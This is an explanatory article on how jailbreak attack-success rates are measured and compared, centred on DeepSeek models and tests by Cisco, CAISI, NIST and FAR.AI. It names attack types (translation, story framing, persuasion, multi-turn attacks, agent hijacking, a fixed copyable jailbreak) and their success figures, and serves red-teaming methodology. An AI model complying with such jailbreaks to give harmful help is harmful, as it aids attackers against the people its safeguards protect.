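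Four of the eight publications don't give the number of tries, and three don't identify the judge. Readers can't correct for a difference in either unless both testers have published it.

Attack success rates can differ greatly depending only on whether a model is tested with its provider's filters. In DeepSeek's test, turning on the company's filters cut R1's rate from 85.9% to 4.3%, with the same model, templates and judge.

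A tester's interests seem more likely to affect which attack it chooses and which figure it puts first than how it counts the answers.

### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If doctors report three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one, you can't tell from the percentages which treatment is better, however many patients took part. Attack success rates have the same problem when one tester allows a single try and another allows hundreds.

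Their paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, so both tests must use the same definition of success, the same kind of requests and the same conditions for the attacker. The second, "measurement validity", requires each test to measure its quantity accurately. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't guarantee that either condition is met.

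Comparing Cisco's 100% for R1 with its 18% for V3.1 fails the first condition. A single tester's comparison of R1 and V3 usually meets it, but could fail the second if the judge makes more mistakes on R1's longer answers.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeded independently at V3.1's single-turn rate of 18%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 86%. The table's last column uses 240 attempts, the standard limit in the conference paper that followed Cisco's test of R1.

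| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 25 | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 91% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 18% | 86% | 99% | nearly 100% |

After 240 attempts, a model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt would look almost as vulnerable as one with a 20% chance.

Some published comparisons are flawed because they allow one attack more answers per request than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older attack. The new method could pick the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack got one answer.

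Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from refusals and some requests are much harder than others. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports results for five hijacking tasks, each tried 25 times on agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have reached practically 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. For example, four tasks with a 71% chance each and a fifth that never worked would average 57% on one try and 80% after 25. Any mixture of easy and hard jailbreak requests would have the same effect.

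The average success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to predict the rate after many attempts. If a model always answers the same 20% of requests and never the others, the rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries, but if it answers every request 20% of the time, the rate gets close to 100% after 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

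Direct-request rates also depend on the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and it answered none of them on a single try. They then repeated each request 100 times at a common default temperature. A language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. Llama 2 7B is old and small, so this result doesn't predict how V4 Pro would behave. But FAR.AI's finding that V4 Pro refused every direct request would be easier to interpret if FAR.AI had reported how many times it tried each one.

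Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on another small model, Vicuna, by giving both the same limit on answers per request. At first, an attack that rephrases the request had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 answers, while one that places the request in a story had 32% with only one. When each could use up to five, the story attack's rate was 66% and the rephrasing attack's was 16%. The new limit also reduced rephrasing from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

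### Errors by the judge

Now let p be the true success rate. If a judge catches a share s of the true successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, the observed rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a judge counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (s = 0.9) and also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes (f = 0.1). A model with a true success rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, and one with a true rate of 95% would appear to have a rate of 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. The errors pull both rates towards the middle and shrink the gap from 90 points to 72. The order of the models stays the same because the errors multiply every gap by the same number, s − f, which is 0.8 here.

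The ranking of two models is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge counts 76% of successful attacks on the first model as successes (s = 0.76), along with 16% of failed ones (f = 0.16). For the second model, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Readers could not see this difference in a report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy.

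*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared common judges on four models, all derived from Mistral 7B, and found that how much the judges disagreed depended heavily on the model. Judges may disagree even more on models as different as R1 and Claude. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

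In DeepSeek's test, GPT-4o judged its own answers as well as those of the other models. Chouldechova and colleagues note that language models can favor their own output when judging, so GPT-4o's rate of 30.4% might be too low.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have an ASR of 63% after 100 tries. Cisco had people verify the jailbreaks in its R1 test, which protects well against this.

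Different judges can disagree widely about how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and had three judges assess the results. One checked only for refusal phrases, one was a classifier trained on human preferences, and one was the language model Qwen3, prompted with the StrongREJECT benchmark's instructions.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
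|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Placing the request in a story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks according to two judges and the lowest according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The first judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrases.

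Nguyen and colleagues didn't check Qwen3's judgments against independent human labels, so its figures may not be accurate. No single correction would reconcile the results from different judges. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that a rule-based judge consistently gave higher success rates than language-model judges did. But Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a judge that searched for refusal phrases gave a persuasion attack a success rate of 0%, while another judge gave up to 43%.

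### The choice of attack, requests and success criterion

In July 2026, CAISI chose the best attack for each model. This usually raises success rates, but it is fairer than using one attack on all models, because a single jailbreak may happen to suit one developer's models. In its hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI raised the success rate from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with a new one developed for that model. That increase is another reason to be cautious about the 8% that NIST reported for US models.

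Reporting only the best of many attacks tends to overstate its success rate, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose 30 jailbreaks all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each on 30 requests. If the results are independent, the best one will score about 68% on average. CAISI avoided this problem in the hijacking part of its July assessment by choosing the attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. It doesn't describe a similar split for the 30 cyber requests, so those scores may be somewhat too high.

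The mix of requests can change the average success rate just as much. In Cisco's May 2026 study of closed models, Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time for bomb threats and 61.3% for murder. A test with nine attacks about bomb threats for every one about murder would average about 9%, and reversing that ratio would raise the average to about 56%. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang warn that the results apply to this set of prompts and don't measure how often models fail in the real world.

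Testers can get very different results even on the same benchmark. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gave R1 HarmBench requests directly and reported an attack success rate of 30%, while Cisco searched for jailbreaks for HarmBench requests and reported 100%.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists a HarmBench score of 0.47 out of 1 for R1, from a set of five Stanford safety tests. If the score is the share of safe answers, the failure rate was 53%. R1's average over the five tests obscures its weakness on HarmBench. The average was 0.87, not far below the 0.91 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because R1 scored at least 0.95 on the other four tests, including one of social bias, which has little to do with jailbreaks.

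Testers also disagree about how helpful an answer must be to count as a success. Under StrongREJECT's rules, a refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and calculates

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5, so it fails, but a judge that counts any compliance as a success would include it.

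Suppose a model responds to 100 jailbreak attempts with 40 detailed answers, 30 vague ones and 30 refusals. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 70% if every answer counts as a success, and 40% if only the detailed answers count. The 70% figure is a better measure of the model's refusal training, while the 40% figure is closer to how often an attacker would get useful help.

### Single-turn and multi-turn rankings

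Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows six of these models. For the two Amazon Nova models, the single-turn rate was calculated by adding the published difference between the single-turn and multi-turn rates to the multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
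| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok had almost the same single-turn rate, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest. That 80-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

All three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, whereas all eight open-weight models in Cisco's 2025 study, including V3.1, did worse. Multi-turn attacks are therefore not always more effective than single messages. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the two tests used different prompts. The single-turn failures were concentrated in areas such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a model with weak safeguards in these areas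 could do badly in that test and still resist a long attempt to get something more dangerous.

Conley and Chang also used Cisco's existing success labels without judging the answers again, and they treat the reliability of those labels as outside the scope of their study. If the judge made different errors in the two tests, those errors could account for part of the change in ranking.

A high single-turn success rate is a serious warning. FAR.AI broke V4 Pro on every request with one fixed text that anyone could copy, and an attacker with such a text doesn't need a long conversation. Amy Chang therefore goes too far when she argues, in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that single-turn scores describe scenarios that attackers don't use.

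### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons are safest between models in the same report that the tester ran in the same way. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 and V3 without filters meets this standard. CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek's downloaded weights with closed American models are weaker, because the closed models ran with their developers' filters.

Large gaps between models tested under one protocol are also fairly reliable. NIST reported 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the US models. Suppose the judge missed half of the true successes against the US models and wrongly flagged 30% of R1-0528's failures. The true rates would then be 16% and about 91%, still 75 points apart. Filters may account for part of such a gap, but plausible judging errors can't remove it. Such errors could erase a difference of five or ten points, even in a large sample.

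Findings that recur across different kinds of tests deserve more confidence than any single percentage. DeepSeek's fixed templates, Cisco's automated search and adaptive conversations, the public jailbreak NIST used, and FAR.AI's three attacks all got a DeepSeek model to comply most of the time. A shared error is unlikely to explain this agreement, because the testers used different requests and judges, and DeepSeek's interest was opposed to the others'. Direct requests also succeeded much less often than the strongest attacks in most tests that measured both.

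The published tests may still share a bias, because a tester who fails to break a model has less to announce. This would make successful attacks look more typical than they are, though the reported attacks still worked. The agreement between testers is good evidence that DeepSeek's models have been easy to jailbreak, but much weaker evidence of change over time, because the test methods changed along with the models.

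### What a shared protocol would have to fix

Concordia AI similarly notes in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that developers' own assessments aren't standardised and that one-off outside tests don't track changes over time. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that a shared protocol is feasible for four American models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak for those models, which is useful because cost can still distinguish models when attacks on all of them succeed so often that their success rates are nearly the same.

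Cisco lists R1, V3.1 and V3.2 among the models it tests with multi-turn attacks for its leaderboard. Those results could be compared across DeepSeek releases if Cisco uses the same attacks and judge for every release. Conley and Chang describe the leaderboard as updated on a rolling basis, so Cisco would need to confirm that the attacks and judge have not changed.

For their results to be comparable, testers would have to use the same weights, temperature, thinking mode and system prompt for each release, and run the model with and without filters. They would also need a common set of requests. They would publish part of it so that outsiders can check it, and hold back the rest so that developers can't train on it.

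Testers should use the same fixed attacks on every model, as well as an adaptive attacker with the same budget for each. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the attack success rate grows with the number of tries, and trying direct requests as many times as the attack. For example, a report could give the rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries, which would distinguish a model that fails at once from one that fails only after many tries.

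The judge should stay the same and have no part in running the attack, and people should check a sample of its decisions for each model. It should score compliance and useful detail separately. Testers should also keep the answers so they can be rescored with a better judge.

Testers should choose all of this before they see any results. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance when it evaluated V4 Pro's capabilities in May 2026, which makes it harder to suspect the agency of picking the tests on which DeepSeek did worst.

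Testers can't use the same attacks forever, because developers learn to block them. Whenever testers add new ones, they would have to test the older models again to keep results comparable, which is easy with DeepSeek's models because their weights are open.
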